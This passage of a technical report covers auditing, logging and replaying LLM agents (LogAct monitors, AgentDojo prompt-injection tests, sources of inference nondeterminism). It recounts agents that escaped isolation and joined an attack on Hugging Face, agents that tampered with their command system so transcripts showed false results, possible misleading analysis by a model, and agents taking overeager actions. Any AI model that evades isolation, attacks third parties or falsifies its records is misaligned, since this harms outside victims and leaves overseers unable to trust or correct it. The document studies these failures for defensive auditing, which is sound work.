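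Compaction is one such point. When a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces older messages with a summary. Suppose a manager tells the refund agent at the start to ask before refunding more than 100, the summary omits this instruction, and the agent later refunds 300. A log of tool calls shows the refund without the reason for it. A full playback reproduces the refund, but the auditor still has to notice that the instruction disappeared. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which compaction methods kept on average only 17 per cent of users' constraints.

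A harness may merge and rewrite entries in the agent's long-term memory. The rewritten entry can keep a claim but lose its source, so a customer's assertion that he is entitled to refunds may appear in a later session as an established fact. In one cited study, this kind of loss occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

Rolling back a failed attempt can leave traces that the harness cannot detect. The harness may restore the files and delete the attempt from the conversation while the model's server keeps the KV cache from the deleted text. Shah and Kathrotia report tests on openly available models in which this leftover state changed a decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the deleted text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. They expect the problem mainly on servers that keep a session open between turns.

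For replay, this means two requests with the same hash can get different answers for a reason the harness never logged. If a commercial provider hides its cache, the harness can only record that it could not inspect the cache.

Shah and Kathrotia propose logging every such transfer, with hashes and source labels for its inputs and outputs. They tested this on 240 runs and inserted faults into half of them. A log of only the tool calls detected 16.7 per cent of the faulty runs, while the full records detected 98.3 per cent with no false alarms. Each record took up about 524 bytes, and the median time to write one was between 12.5 and 81.6 microseconds. The inserted faults occurred at the same transfers that the records cover, so the detection rate in real use could be much lower.

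*Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a journal that saves the full changing state of a simulated world, including the agents' memories and unfinished actions, but not the state of the language model or its random number generator. In 12 scripted runs, replay matched all 156 saved states without calling a model. The researchers then damaged the journals in 1,332 ways, for example by deleting, swapping or altering records. The checker rejected every damaged journal, provided it had a separately stored copy of the original final record to reveal whether the end of the log was missing.

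Without that copy, the checker accepted all 144 journals that the researchers had cut off after a complete step, because removing the last records breaks no link in a hash chain. If someone cuts the refund log after event 3, it looks like a valid record of an agent that looked up an order and stopped. Journals also passed when the researchers altered some details and recomputed the hashes, unless the checker compared them with the original hashes.

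Shah and Kathrotia's design does not protect against an operator who can rewrite the stored records. Like Alice in the virtual machine audit, an agent's overseer would need to collect the latest hash at intervals during the run, before anyone has a reason to shorten the log.

### The records of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research found during six days at OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research both study risks from AI.

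The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example after running a command that prints the date.

To check the transcripts against the message board, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for their origin. They found the exact action that had sent the message for 93 of them, and only the likely agent or script for six more. Two of those six came from periods missing from the transcript because the agent's container (its isolated workspace) had been reset. METR estimates that the transcripts cover a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. An earlier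 set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, covered only about 30 per cent of the activity related to the attack, so even a perfect replay of them would have left out most of that activity.

About 7 per cent of the transcripts also showed commands or results that did not match what had happened, because agents had tampered with the system that runs their commands. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Recorded playback would only repeat the false results, so an investigator would need a second record from outside the part of the system the agents controlled.

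The main methods METR lists all analyse records, and none involves rerunning an agent. The investigators could not query the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They used another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to search the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour. Sol had powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that some of Sol's analysis was deliberately misleading.

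METR's account of why the agents joined the attack therefore relies on the reasoning the agents wrote at the time. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and METR thinks this pushed them to look for ways to cheat. To test that explanation, researchers would have to start the same model again with solvable tasks and measure how often it still joined the attack.

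## LogAct, an agent whose monitors read a shared log

In LogAct, a design that researchers at Meta published in April 2026, an agent writes each action to a shared log before carrying it out, so other programs can read the entry and stop the action. By contrast, METR's investigators had to work out after the attack what OpenAI's agents had done.

LogAct splits the agent into four kinds of component. The Driver builds the prompts, calls the language model and keeps the conversation history. The Voters judge each proposed action, and the Decider applies a policy to their votes. The Executor carries out the actions that the Decider approves. The components work together through an ordered log called the AgentBus. Each entry has a type that determines which components may write it and which act on it.

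### One action, from request to result

In the refund case, the log might look like this, leaving out the step where the agent looks up the order:

| Position | Type | Content | Written by | Acted on by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policy | Both Voters must approve | Administrator | All components |
| 2 | Mail | A customer asks for a refund on order 17 | Customer | Driver |
| 3 | Inference output | The model's response, which proposes a refund of 80 | Driver | Driver, optionally Voters |
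| 4 | Intention | Pay the customer 80 | Driver | Voters |
| 5 | Vote | Approve | Rule-based Voter | Decider, optionally other Voters |
| 6 | Vote | Approve | Voter that uses a language model | Decider, optionally other Voters |
| 7 | Commit | The payment may go ahead | Decider | Executor |
| 8 | Result | Paid 80 | Executor | Driver |

If either Voter had refused, the Decider would have written an abort at position 7. The Driver would have acted on that abort, and the Executor would never have received a commit.

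The log enforces these permissions, so the Executor cannot approve its own actions by writing a vote or a commit. Only privileged administrators can set the voting policy, because a policy can turn off the checks. Under "on by default", for instance, the Decider commits every intention without waiting for a vote.

The Executor runs code that a language model wrote. LogAct's designers assume that this code could do anything, so they confine the Executor to a sandbox that has selective access to the real systems but cannot reach the machines that run the Voters and the Decider. Voters that use a language model normally have no access to the environment, because instructions planted in a web page (a prompt injection) could mislead the Voter as well as the agent.

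Voters are monitors, not replicas of the agent, and they all read the same log entries in the same order. A Voter that crashes can load a saved copy of its state and resume reading the log from the point where that copy was saved. Administrators can also replace Voters while the agent is running. The log records this policy change as an entry, so every component can determine which policy applied to which intention.

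### Why the log includes the model's outputs

Classical replicas need only a log of inputs, but LogAct's designers give two reasons why an agent needs more. The model's responses vary, and an agent changes a world that all its replicas share, whereas a classical replica changes its own private copy of the system's state. If three replicas of an agent each processed the refund request, the customer could receive three payments.

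Recording the model's outputs solves the first problem. A replacement Driver loads a saved conversation, then plays back the recorded outputs to rebuild the rest of its history exactly.

The second problem remains, and it determines which components LogAct can replicate. The Decider is the simplest to copy because its only state is the current policy, and it always makes the same decision from the same votes. Two Deciders can run at once, because the second only writes a duplicate decision, which the Executor ignores.

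Voters also save their state so that a replacement can restore it. A restarted Voter that uses a language model might judge the same intention differently, but the Decider works from the votes in the log and does not need to reproduce the reasoning behind them.

The Driver is a replicated state machine too, but only one may be active at a time. Two active Drivers would each respond to the customer's message, and the agent might propose the refund twice. A new Driver therefore begins by writing an entry that declares it the Driver. Suppose Driver B takes over while Driver A is still working:

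| Position | Entry | How every component treats it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Driver A proposes looking up the order | Valid |
| 9 | Driver B declares itself the Driver | B replaces A |
| 10 | Driver A proposes a refund | Ignored |

Every component reads position 9 before position 10, so they all reach the same conclusion, even if driver A sent its proposal before it had read B's declaration. They don't need to compare clocks or check whether A is still running. A shuts down when it reads B's declaration, unless it has sent a newer declaration of its own that is not yet in the log.

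The Executor is the one component LogAct cannot replicate. Suppose it crashes after the commit at position 7 but before writing a result. The log shows that the payment was approved, but not whether the customer received it. If a new Executor replays the entry, it may pay twice.

LogAct is therefore designed to execute each action at most once. A restarted Executor writes a special result entry to report the restart, and the Driver passes this to the model. The model can then propose checking the payment system, and perhaps undoing or repeating the payment. These proposals go through the Voters like any others. The old Executor may still be running, so either the new one has to cut off the old one's access to outside services, or those services have to tolerate duplicate requests.

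### Consistency, safety and a bad approval

LogAct defines the log's guarantees by comparing the log with the environment. Let I_1, I_2, …, I_n be the committed intentions in order, E_0 the environment at the start, and E_k the environment after the Executor has supposedly carried out the first k intentions.

Consistency means that, for every k, faithfully carrying out the first k intentions from E_0 produces E_k. The log is then an accurate record of what the agent did.

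Safety depends on a set of rules S that a person supplies, such as "never refund more than the price of the order". The log is safe if faithfully carrying out its intentions would satisfy S after every step, assuming that E_0 satisfies S. Voters cannot apply such rules perfectly, so they enforce an approximation, and the designers call the resulting guarantee Enforced-Safety. For example, if the Voters only refuse refunds above 100, they would approve a refund of 90 on an order that cost 80, which satisfies Enforced-Safety but violates Safety.

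The effect of a bad approval depends on what the approved action changes:

| What the action changes | Does the log still match the environment? | Do the Voters' rules still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the environment | Yes | Yes |
| The Executor | Possibly not | Yes |
| The Voters or the Decider | Yes | Possibly not |

The excessive refund is an example of the first case. LogAct's designers call this case benign and common, and expect reasonable Voters to limit the damage to something like one wrong row in a database. They acknowledge that a badly mistaken Voter could approve deleting an entire production system, in which case the log would still accurately record what happened.

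In the second case, the approved code alters the Executor so that it misreports later actions. For example, the Executor could pay 800 and write "Paid 80" in the log. An auditor would miss this by reading only the log, but could find it by comparing the log with the payment company's records.

The designers consider the third case the worst. If an action replaces the Voters with puppets, they approve every later action, and the log accurately records them all. The defence is to run the Voters and the Decider on separate infrastructure under separate identities. But in the experiments they were separated from the Executor only by running as different processes, and the Driver ran alongside the Executor. The researchers built three versions of LogAct, and only the one written from scratch separates the Driver from the Executor.

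The access rules apply only to the agent's components, so a company that runs the log could still rewrite it. An outside auditor would need a safeguard such as the signed hashes in accountable virtual machines.

### Overhead and attacks

The researchers first measured the cost of logging on a small task, in which an agent wrote, compiled and ran a C program. The agent spent most of its time waiting for the language model. Voting took the next largest share, but far less. The task took about 30 seconds and produced about 80 KB of log, of which 70 KB was the agent's standing instructions. Even at that rate, an hour of logging would take less than 10 MB. This is a small fraction of the size of the Counterstrike log, because LogAct does not record the clock readings and interrupts inside the machine.

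To test the Voters, the researchers used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted task. Utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. The researchers compared an older model from 2024, with and without Voters, with a newer model that had no Voters:

| | Successful attacks | Utility | Average time per task |
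|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, no Voters | 48.2% | 81.4% | 6.7 s |
| Older model, rule-based Voter | 1.4% | 49.5% | 10.6 s |
| Older model, both Voters | 1.4% | 78.4% | 12.2 s |
| Newer model, no Voters | 0% | 91.8% | 13.3 s |

The rule-based Voter stopped almost all the attacks but also blocked many useful actions. Adding a second Voter that used the older model itself restored most of the lost utility. Together, the two Voters made tasks 82 per cent slower than with no defence and used 13 per cent more tokens. The 1.4 per cent of attacks that still succeeded only made the agent give a certain reply. These attacks required no action on the environment, so the Driver never wrote an intention for the Voters to block.

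The low attack rate probably overstates how well the rules would work against new attacks, because the researchers produced them by having a language model examine the older model's runs on the benchmark. The newer model did better than any of the defended versions, but it came out after AgentDojo and may have been trained on it.

The two-Voter test used a policy under which either Voter could approve an action. This explains why utility recovered, but it is riskier than requiring both. As an illustration, suppose each Voter approves 90 per cent of harmless actions and 10 per cent of harmful ones, and their mistakes are independent:

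| Policy | Harmless actions approved | Harmful actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| One Voter | 90% | 10% |
| Either Voter can approve | 99% | 19% |
| Both Voters must approve | 81% | 1% |

The second Voter let no additional attacks through in the test, even though nearly half of the attacks succeeded when the same model acted as the agent. Its prompt contained the first Voter's decision and an instruction to compare the proposed action with the user's original request. But the second Voter also read tool outputs that could contain planted instructions, so an attacker who knew about it could address some of those instructions to it.

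### Recovering from the log

In another experiment, an agent had to compute a checksum, a short number that identifies a file's contents, for each of 2,000 folders. The researchers repeated the task until one run, the eighth, exceeded a three-minute limit. They then started a recovery agent and told it to read the intentions in the first agent's log, avoid repeating work and fix anything slow.

The first agent had processed 1,184 folders in about 155 seconds. The recovery agent spent 31 seconds reading the log, checking the output file and testing a faster method, and then finished the other 816 folders in 0.36 seconds. In this one run, the log of intentions helped another agent diagnose a fault. The run is a weak test of safe recovery, because computing a checksum twice does no harm. Recovering from a crash in the middle of a refund would be harder.

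A monitor may also have very little time to react. In the recovery agent's log, the intention to process the 816 folders, its approval and its result all have the timestamp 11:27:07. The policy was "on by default", so nothing waited for a vote. A person watching the log would have seen the action only after it was over. That single intention covered 816 separate operations, which the log records as one piece of code and a one-line result.

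Monitors can be useful even when they cannot block anything. The researchers had six agents add type annotations to a large Python codebase, and in one version a supervising agent read their logs and sent them advice. With the supervisor, the agents finished 17 per cent more files in the same time and used 41 per cent fewer tokens. At the start, the supervisor mostly passed on fixes for problems that several agents would otherwise have solved separately.

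### When a Voter is wrong

Evidence from a widely used product suggests that Voters based on language models make many mistakes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a model-based classifier approves or blocks actions so that the user doesn't have to. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, the classifier checks every tool call by default on the company's Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

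In Anthropic's own tests, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of actions in real traffic. It missed 17 per cent of real "overeager" actions, in which the agent did something the user did not intend. If each such action had an independent 17 per cent chance of approval, an agent that attempted four would have a 53 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

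Asking a person to approve each action may work less well than using a classifier. Hyrax reports a later comparison by Anthropic, in which human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent) and the classifier stopped 937 (89 per cent). The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after they had answered 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

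A Voter can also approve a series of actions that are each reasonable but cause harm together. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates a service outage. The agent reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them, and prepares a message to the team. Reading the logs and sending the message are both normal, but the message may reveal the key. A LogAct Voter could catch this if it read the earlier results, but not if it considered only the intention to send a message.

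Cordon holds back messages and other outside effects until it can check the task as a whole. On 45 risky workflows, it stopped every violation before it took effect, while its developers' versions of existing defences stopped 14. The developers ran this comparison themselves and did not include LogAct.

### When the environment changes after the vote

LogAct at first defines Consistency as if only the agent changed the environment, but customers, other programs and scheduled jobs change it too. The revised definition therefore starts each action from the actual environment just before the action runs, including any changes others have made since the previous action. Safety then covers only the agent's own actions, which must not take the environment from a safe state to an unsafe one, though someone else's actions still could.

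This makes it risky for a Voter to rely on what it reads from the environment. Suppose the rules forbid an overdraft, an account holds 100, and the agent proposes a withdrawal of 80. A Voter checks the balance and approves, but the customer withdraws 50 at a cash machine before the Executor acts. The Executor then withdraws 80 and the balance falls to −30, even though the Voter read the balance correctly and the Executor followed the log exactly.

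The LogAct paper suggests that Voters examine the logic of the action instead. The agent could propose "withdraw 80 only if the balance is at least 80". This is safe at any balance if the bank checks the condition and makes the withdrawal in a single step. In the example, the bank would refuse and the balance would stay at 50. However, many outside services may not offer conditional operations like this.

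Security researchers call the problem a time-of-check to time-of-use vulnerability. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the term to agents that read a state in one step and assume in a later step that the state has not changed. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that researchers have found the problem in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change after the agent plans an action and before it acts.

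Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, measured how often such conflicts occur when several agents work on the same retail orders. For example, one agent might cancel an order while another changes its delivery address. With four agents and no protection, each run produced an average of 4.97 conflicting changes. Locking an order during each tool call only reduced the average to 4.91, because the order was unlocked while the agent was planning. Locking it for the agent's whole task prevented every conflict but made agents wait an average of 112 milliseconds.

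Checking again just before each write also prevented every conflict, but the agents then had to deal with rejected writes. When a real language model did the planning, there were three rejections per run with four agents and seven per run with eight agents. Atomix, the researchers' own system, also had no conflicts. It waits until no earlier work on the same order can still arrive, and cancels a task if the information it relied on has changed. But it covers only tool calls that pass through its own software, so it could not stop an employee from editing the order by hand.

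### Actions that nobody can take back

LogAct can block an action before it happens, but whether it can reverse one afterwards depends on what is possible in the outside world. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that only 27 offered any way to roll back a change. Even when software can restore its own state, it often can't exactly undo the effects of a payment or a message.

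Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that agents should not send, because the task had failed or the agent had since abandoned its plan. A system that tried to repair the effects afterwards let 400 through. Restarting from a saved checkpoint let 200 through, because the restarted agents sent some emails again. Atomix held each email until the whole task was ready to finish and let none through. When the researchers wrongly labelled the emails as reversible, Atomix let 300 through.

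Holding back actions does not help when a task needs two irreversible ones. For example, an agent might have to pay a supplier and email a customer, and the email might fail permanently after the payment has gone through. Software running on top of the two services cannot make both actions succeed or fail together unless the services support it, which ordinary email servers and most web interfaces do not. Atomix can then only stop and record which action went through and which failed.

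## Why the same prompt gives different outputs, and what it costs to stop this

LogAct stores every response from the model because the model may respond differently next time. If engineers could remove that variation, an auditor could recompute a response from its prompt and compare it with the log bit by bit. This would expose forged responses, which recorded playback does not detect.

Turning off random sampling does not remove the variation. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, at temperature zero. The model returned 80 different completions, and the most common appeared 78 times (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*).

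The first 102 tokens were the same in every run and ended with the date of Feynman's birth and the word "in". The runs first differed at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Most of the 992 diverged from one another later in the text. After the lab replaced some of the software that does the model's arithmetic, all 1,000 completions were identical.

### Rounding and the order of addition

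Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Each addition rounds its result to fit, so the order of the additions can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab gives this example:

(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

In the first line, the exact value of the bracket has 22 digits, but the format keeps only about 16, so the 0.1 is lost. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. The lab also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

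A language model's logits come from very long sums, which a computer can divide up in different ways. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORUN*, illustrate this with a row of four numbers. Suppose the numbers are 1,230, 4, 4 and 4, and the format keeps three significant digits:

| | Steps | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One processor core adds the whole row | 1,230 + 4 rounds to 1,230, and so do the next two additions | 1,230 |
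| Two cores add half the row each | 1,230 + 4 rounds to 1,230, 4 + 4 = 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240 | 1,240 |

The exact total is 1,242. Both methods follow the rules of the format, but they give different answers.

### How other people's requests change the order

Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips with many cores that work in parallel. A kernel is the program for one GPU operation, such as multiplying two matrices.

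To keep the cores busy, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports 845 tokens per second in total with 10 requests in the batch and 931 with 11, so the eleventh request did not slow down the others. The batch can change at every token, as new requests arrive and old ones finish.

With a large batch, each core can add up whole rows by itself, as in the first line of the table. With only one row, this would leave most cores idle, and many kernels therefore split the row between several cores, as in the second line. So a user would get 1,230 from a busy server and 1,240 from a quiet one.

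*God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) shows the code of a kernel, written by an AI agent, that splits KV caches differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. When the caches are long, the kernel cuts each one into 64 pieces for one request, 33 for two and 9 for eight. The researchers confirmed that batches affected the results of 19 out of 83 published AI-written kernels.

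### What the older explanation misses

Many engineers used to attribute the differing outputs to parallel cores. Cores finish in an unpredictable order, so if each adds its result to a shared total as soon as it is ready (an "atomic add"), the order of additions changes from run to run.

Thinking Machines Lab points out that a language model normally computes its logits without atomic adds. When several cores share a sum, the software can store their partial results and combine them in a fixed order. The lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time, although many cores worked in parallel.

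A server that processes exactly the same batches will therefore repeat its outputs. In Schneider's terms, it can be a state machine whose inputs include everyone's requests and how the server grouped them into batches. One user's prompt is only part of that input, so to the user the output seems to vary for no reason.

The older explanation still holds for a few kernels. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran several families of models repeatedly under fixed conditions. The results matched bit for bit, except for some models with weights compressed to whole numbers. He traced these exceptions to kernels that use atomic adds, and the variation disappeared when he ran the same model with a different kernel.

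Cankaya also found that changing the number of other requests in the batch often altered the results for the request he was watching, but changing their text never did. The variation he measured therefore came from batch size, not from one user's text affecting another's response.

### How a rounding error becomes a different word

Most rounding differences are too small to change which token is chosen. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared runs with different batch sizes at temperature zero and counted how often the next token differed when the preceding text was identical. Across five models and three sets of test questions, this happened at 0.3 to 1.3 per cent of steps.

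These small rates add up over a long response. For Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems, the rate was 0.48 per cent. If each token independently had that chance of changing, a 200-token answer would have a 62 per cent chance of containing at least one change.

The changes mostly occurred where two tokens had nearly equal scores. For four of the five models, the token chosen in the other run was always among the three highest-scoring. Gond and colleagues found that two runs often matched for hundreds of tokens before they first differed, then differed again almost immediately.

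### Batch-invariant kernels

Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem with batch-invariant kernels. Bao and colleagues define the property formally. Let K(B)_i be the kernel's output for the request at position i of batch B. If the same request is at position i of batch B and position j of batch B′, then

K(B)_i = K(B′)_j

must hold in every bit, whatever the size of the two batches and whatever else they contain. The kernel can still round, as long as it always rounds the same request in the same way.

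Operations that treat each number separately already behave like this. The lab had to change three operations that add many numbers together.

**Normalisation** rescales each token's vector using the sum of its squared entries. The batch-invariant version always processes each vector on a single core. With a small batch, this leaves some cores idle, but the operation is short, so the lab accepts the delay.

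**Matrix multiplication** fills a table of results, each of which is a long sum. Kernels divide the table into tiles and give each tile to a core. A table of 1,024 by 1,024 results contains only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to keep a large GPU busy, so an ordinary kernel may also split the sums. For small batches, it may also use different hardware instructions, which can add the numbers in a different order. The lab used one configuration for every batch size. Its kernel was about 20 per cent slower than cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library.

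That figure depends on the hardware and the size of the matrices. When Gond and colleagues tested the lab's kernel on an NVIDIA H100 with matrices from Llama-3.1-8B, it peaked at 194 trillion operations per second, while cuBLAS reached 527 trillion.

**Attention** combines information from earlier tokens, using the keys and values in the KV cache. During decode, each request has only one new token but may have thousands of earlier ones, so summing over them on one core would be slow. An ordinary kernel splits the work across cores, and might cut a cache of 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 when the server is quiet and two pieces of 500 when it is busy. The lab instead fixed the size of the pieces, so the same cache always becomes three pieces of 256 tokens and one of 232, however many cores are free.

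The lab also made attention add numbers in the same order during prefill and decode. An auditor can then process a finished transcript in one prefill pass and get a result that exactly matches the original token-by-token run. The software does this by putting new keys and values into the cache before attention starts. With pieces of 32 tokens, 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones would fill five pieces if processed separately but four if processed together, which would change the order of addition.

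The lab measured the total slowdown by generating 1,000 responses of about 100 tokens each with Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, on one GPU. vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, took 26 seconds with its ordinary kernels. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a version with faster attention took 42, which is 62 per cent longer than with the ordinary kernels. The lab says it had put little effort into speed.

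Later work suggests that a developer who designs the kernels for one model can reduce this overhead. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and serving. Decode uses two attention kernels. One keeps each request on a single core. The other is used when the last few requests would leave many cores idle, and it spreads each request over several cores but adds in the same order as the first. DeepSeek calls the overhead for decode negligible but gives no figure.

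### SGLang's deterministic mode

SGLang, another program for serving language models, offers batch invariance as an option. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* explains how SGLang's developers extended the Thinking Machines kernels to work with more of the features that production servers use.

One of these features cuts long prompts into chunks. Suppose two prompts of 6,000 tokens arrive and a chunk can hold 8,192. SGLang normally fills the chunk with the first prompt and the first 2,192 tokens of the second, so the length of one user's prompt determines where another's is cut. In deterministic mode, SGLang cuts only at multiples of the fixed piece size. If that size is 2,048, it puts 2,048 tokens of the second prompt in the chunk and leaves the rest for later.

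The mode also works at temperatures above zero. Each request can have its own seed, and SGLang computes the random numbers from that seed instead of taking them from a stream shared by the whole batch.

LMSYS tested Qwen3-8B on an NVIDIA H200 with 256 requests at a time. With two of the three attention kernels that SGLang supports, deterministic mode took 24 to 46 per cent longer than normal mode, with an average of 34 per cent. With the third, it took 45 to 55 per cent longer. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

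Deterministic mode slows every request on the server, because all the requests in a batch go through the same kernels. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests in SGLang, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. Turning on deterministic mode for that one cut the whole server's throughput from 931 tokens per second to 415.

### LLM-42: decode, verify and roll back

LLM-42 keeps the fast kernels and corrects their occasional mistakes. It relies on position invariance, a weaker property than batch invariance. A position-invariant kernel gives a request the same result regardless of its position in the batch or the other requests there, as long as the batch's size and shape stay the same. Most standard kernels already have this property.

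LLM-42 first generates tokens with the ordinary kernels and withholds them from the user. A verifier then runs the same model over these tokens in a batch of fixed shape, which gives repeatable results. The verifier processes the tokens in a single pass, which is much faster than generating them.

Suppose the refund agent's last confirmed token is "I", and the fast kernels continue with "will", "refund" and "you". The verifier reads all four tokens and computes what should follow each one:

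| Text so far | Fast kernels | Verifier | What LLM-42 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | will | will | Keeps "will" |
| I will | refund | escalate | Replaces "refund" with "escalate" |
| I will refund | you | you | Discards "you", which followed the wrong token |

Generation then resumes from "I will escalate". Each check confirms at least one new token, so the process cannot get stuck. LLM-42 also replaces the fast run's KV cache entries with the verifier's, because small differences in the cache could affect later tokens.

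Checking more tokens at once makes better use of the GPU, but more of them have to be discarded after a mismatch. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, LLM-42 recomputed about 7 per cent of tokens when it checked 32 at a time and 46 per cent when it checked 256. It therefore checks short stretches from several requests together.

Users can choose which requests LLM-42 makes repeatable. In the test with 11 requests, it made one repeatable and still generated 911 tokens per second. An overseer could therefore ask for repeatable runs of a few high-risk agents without slowing other users as much as a batch-invariant server would.

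The current version of LLM-42 cannot reuse the KV cache from earlier turns, because its prefill and decode add numbers in different orders. This is a particular drawback for agents, since one that calls a tool 50 times would have to process its history again after each call.

MarginGate reduces checking by running a verifier only when the two highest logits are close. On Llama-3.1-8B, it checked 18.6 per cent of steps and cut LLM-42's added delay by a factor of 2.23, while still making every tested response repeatable. On a model trained for long reasoning, it had to check about half the steps. Chu and colleagues choose the threshold for "close" by testing, so a rare change at a wider gap could still go unchecked.

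### CoRun: padding to a fixed shape

CoRun also relies on position invariance, but it prevents the variation instead of correcting it. It processes each prompt alone, so no other request can affect the prefill. During decode, it keeps the batch size fixed, at 256 in the paper's tests. If only 200 requests are active, CoRun fills the other 56 places with dummy tokens.

CoRun never splits a request's attention sum between cores during decode, and it always adds results from multiple GPUs in the same order. Each request also has its own random number generator, so its draws do not depend on its place in the batch.

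Zhao and colleagues prove by induction, as in the argument for replicas, that the output is repeatable. Processing the prompt separately from other prompts fixes the first state, and the constant batch shape and separate random numbers fix every later step. The proof assumes that the hardware, software versions, number format and division of the model across GPUs stay the same.

CoRun is faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode because it keeps the fast kernels. In one decode step with 32 requests, CoRun took 32.6 milliseconds, while vLLM took 88.4 in batch-invariant mode and 19.4 in its ordinary mode.

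Padding wastes computation when a server has few requests. With a single active request, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode once the fixed batch size exceeded 64. CoRun also processes prompts one by one, which delays the first output tokens. When 256 requests arrived together, it spent the first 30 seconds only processing prompts. CoRun is therefore better suited to large offline jobs, such as rerunning thousands of agent transcripts for an evaluation, than to a chat service with changing traffic.

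### Comparing the costs

The developers measured their systems on different models and machines, and against different baselines:

| System | Test | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines kernels | Qwen3-8B, short responses | vLLM's ordinary mode | 62% longer |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Qwen3-8B, H200 | SGLang's normal mode | 34% longer on average with two attention kernels |
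| LLM-42, all requests repeatable | Llama-3.1-8B, H100, eight offline workloads | SGLang's deterministic mode | Faster on seven, 6% slower on one |
| CoRun | Three large models, six workloads | vLLM's batch-invariant mode | 15% to 324% more tokens per second |

The first two rows compare a repeatable system with an ordinary one, so they show how much determinism slows a system. The last two compare two repeatable systems, so CoRun's 324 per cent shows how slow vLLM's batch-invariant mode was on that workload, not that CoRun is faster than ordinary vLLM. LMSYS compares its 34 per cent with the 62 per cent from Thinking Machines Lab, but LMSYS tested much longer texts, so the difference is not a reliable measure of progress.

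Zhao and colleagues also tested LLM-42 and found it slower than both CoRun and vLLM's batch-invariant mode when every request had to be repeatable. Gond and colleagues had found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on most workloads. Both results can be right because the tests used different baselines and loads. Which system adds the least overhead depends on how busy the server is and how many of its requests need to be repeatable.

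All these systems guarantee repeatability only on a fixed set-up, and a different type of GPU can still change the result. Separate tests are needed to check whether the guarantee holds.

### Recording the batch size

Cankaya proposes keeping the ordinary kernels and logging the batch size, one whole number, for each pass through the model. An auditor with the same hardware and software could then recompute the response with a batch of the same size and expect the same bits. This works like Schneider's sensor repair, because the batch size still varies unpredictably but becomes a logged input.

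This costs the provider almost nothing, but the user still gets different answers at busy and quiet times. It helps someone check a past response, but two live replicas can still differ unless they also use the same batch sizes.

In the AI-written kernel that Bao and colleagues examined, the number of pieces also depends on the average length of the KV caches in the batch. An auditor of a server with such a kernel would also need to know how long the other users' texts were.

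### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models, including Qwen3-235B, use a mixture of experts. Parts of the network consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. This routing can make a response depend on the batch in two further ways.

Some designs limit how many tokens an expert may process at once. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) sets the limit as

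C = γ × N̄

where N̄ is the average number of tokens per expert and γ is a chosen factor. Suppose two experts share a batch of four tokens, each token goes to one expert, and γ is 1, so each expert accepts two tokens. If two tokens from other users have already filled the expert that a customer's token needs, that token loses its place. In another batch, the other users' tokens might go elsewhere and leave room for it.

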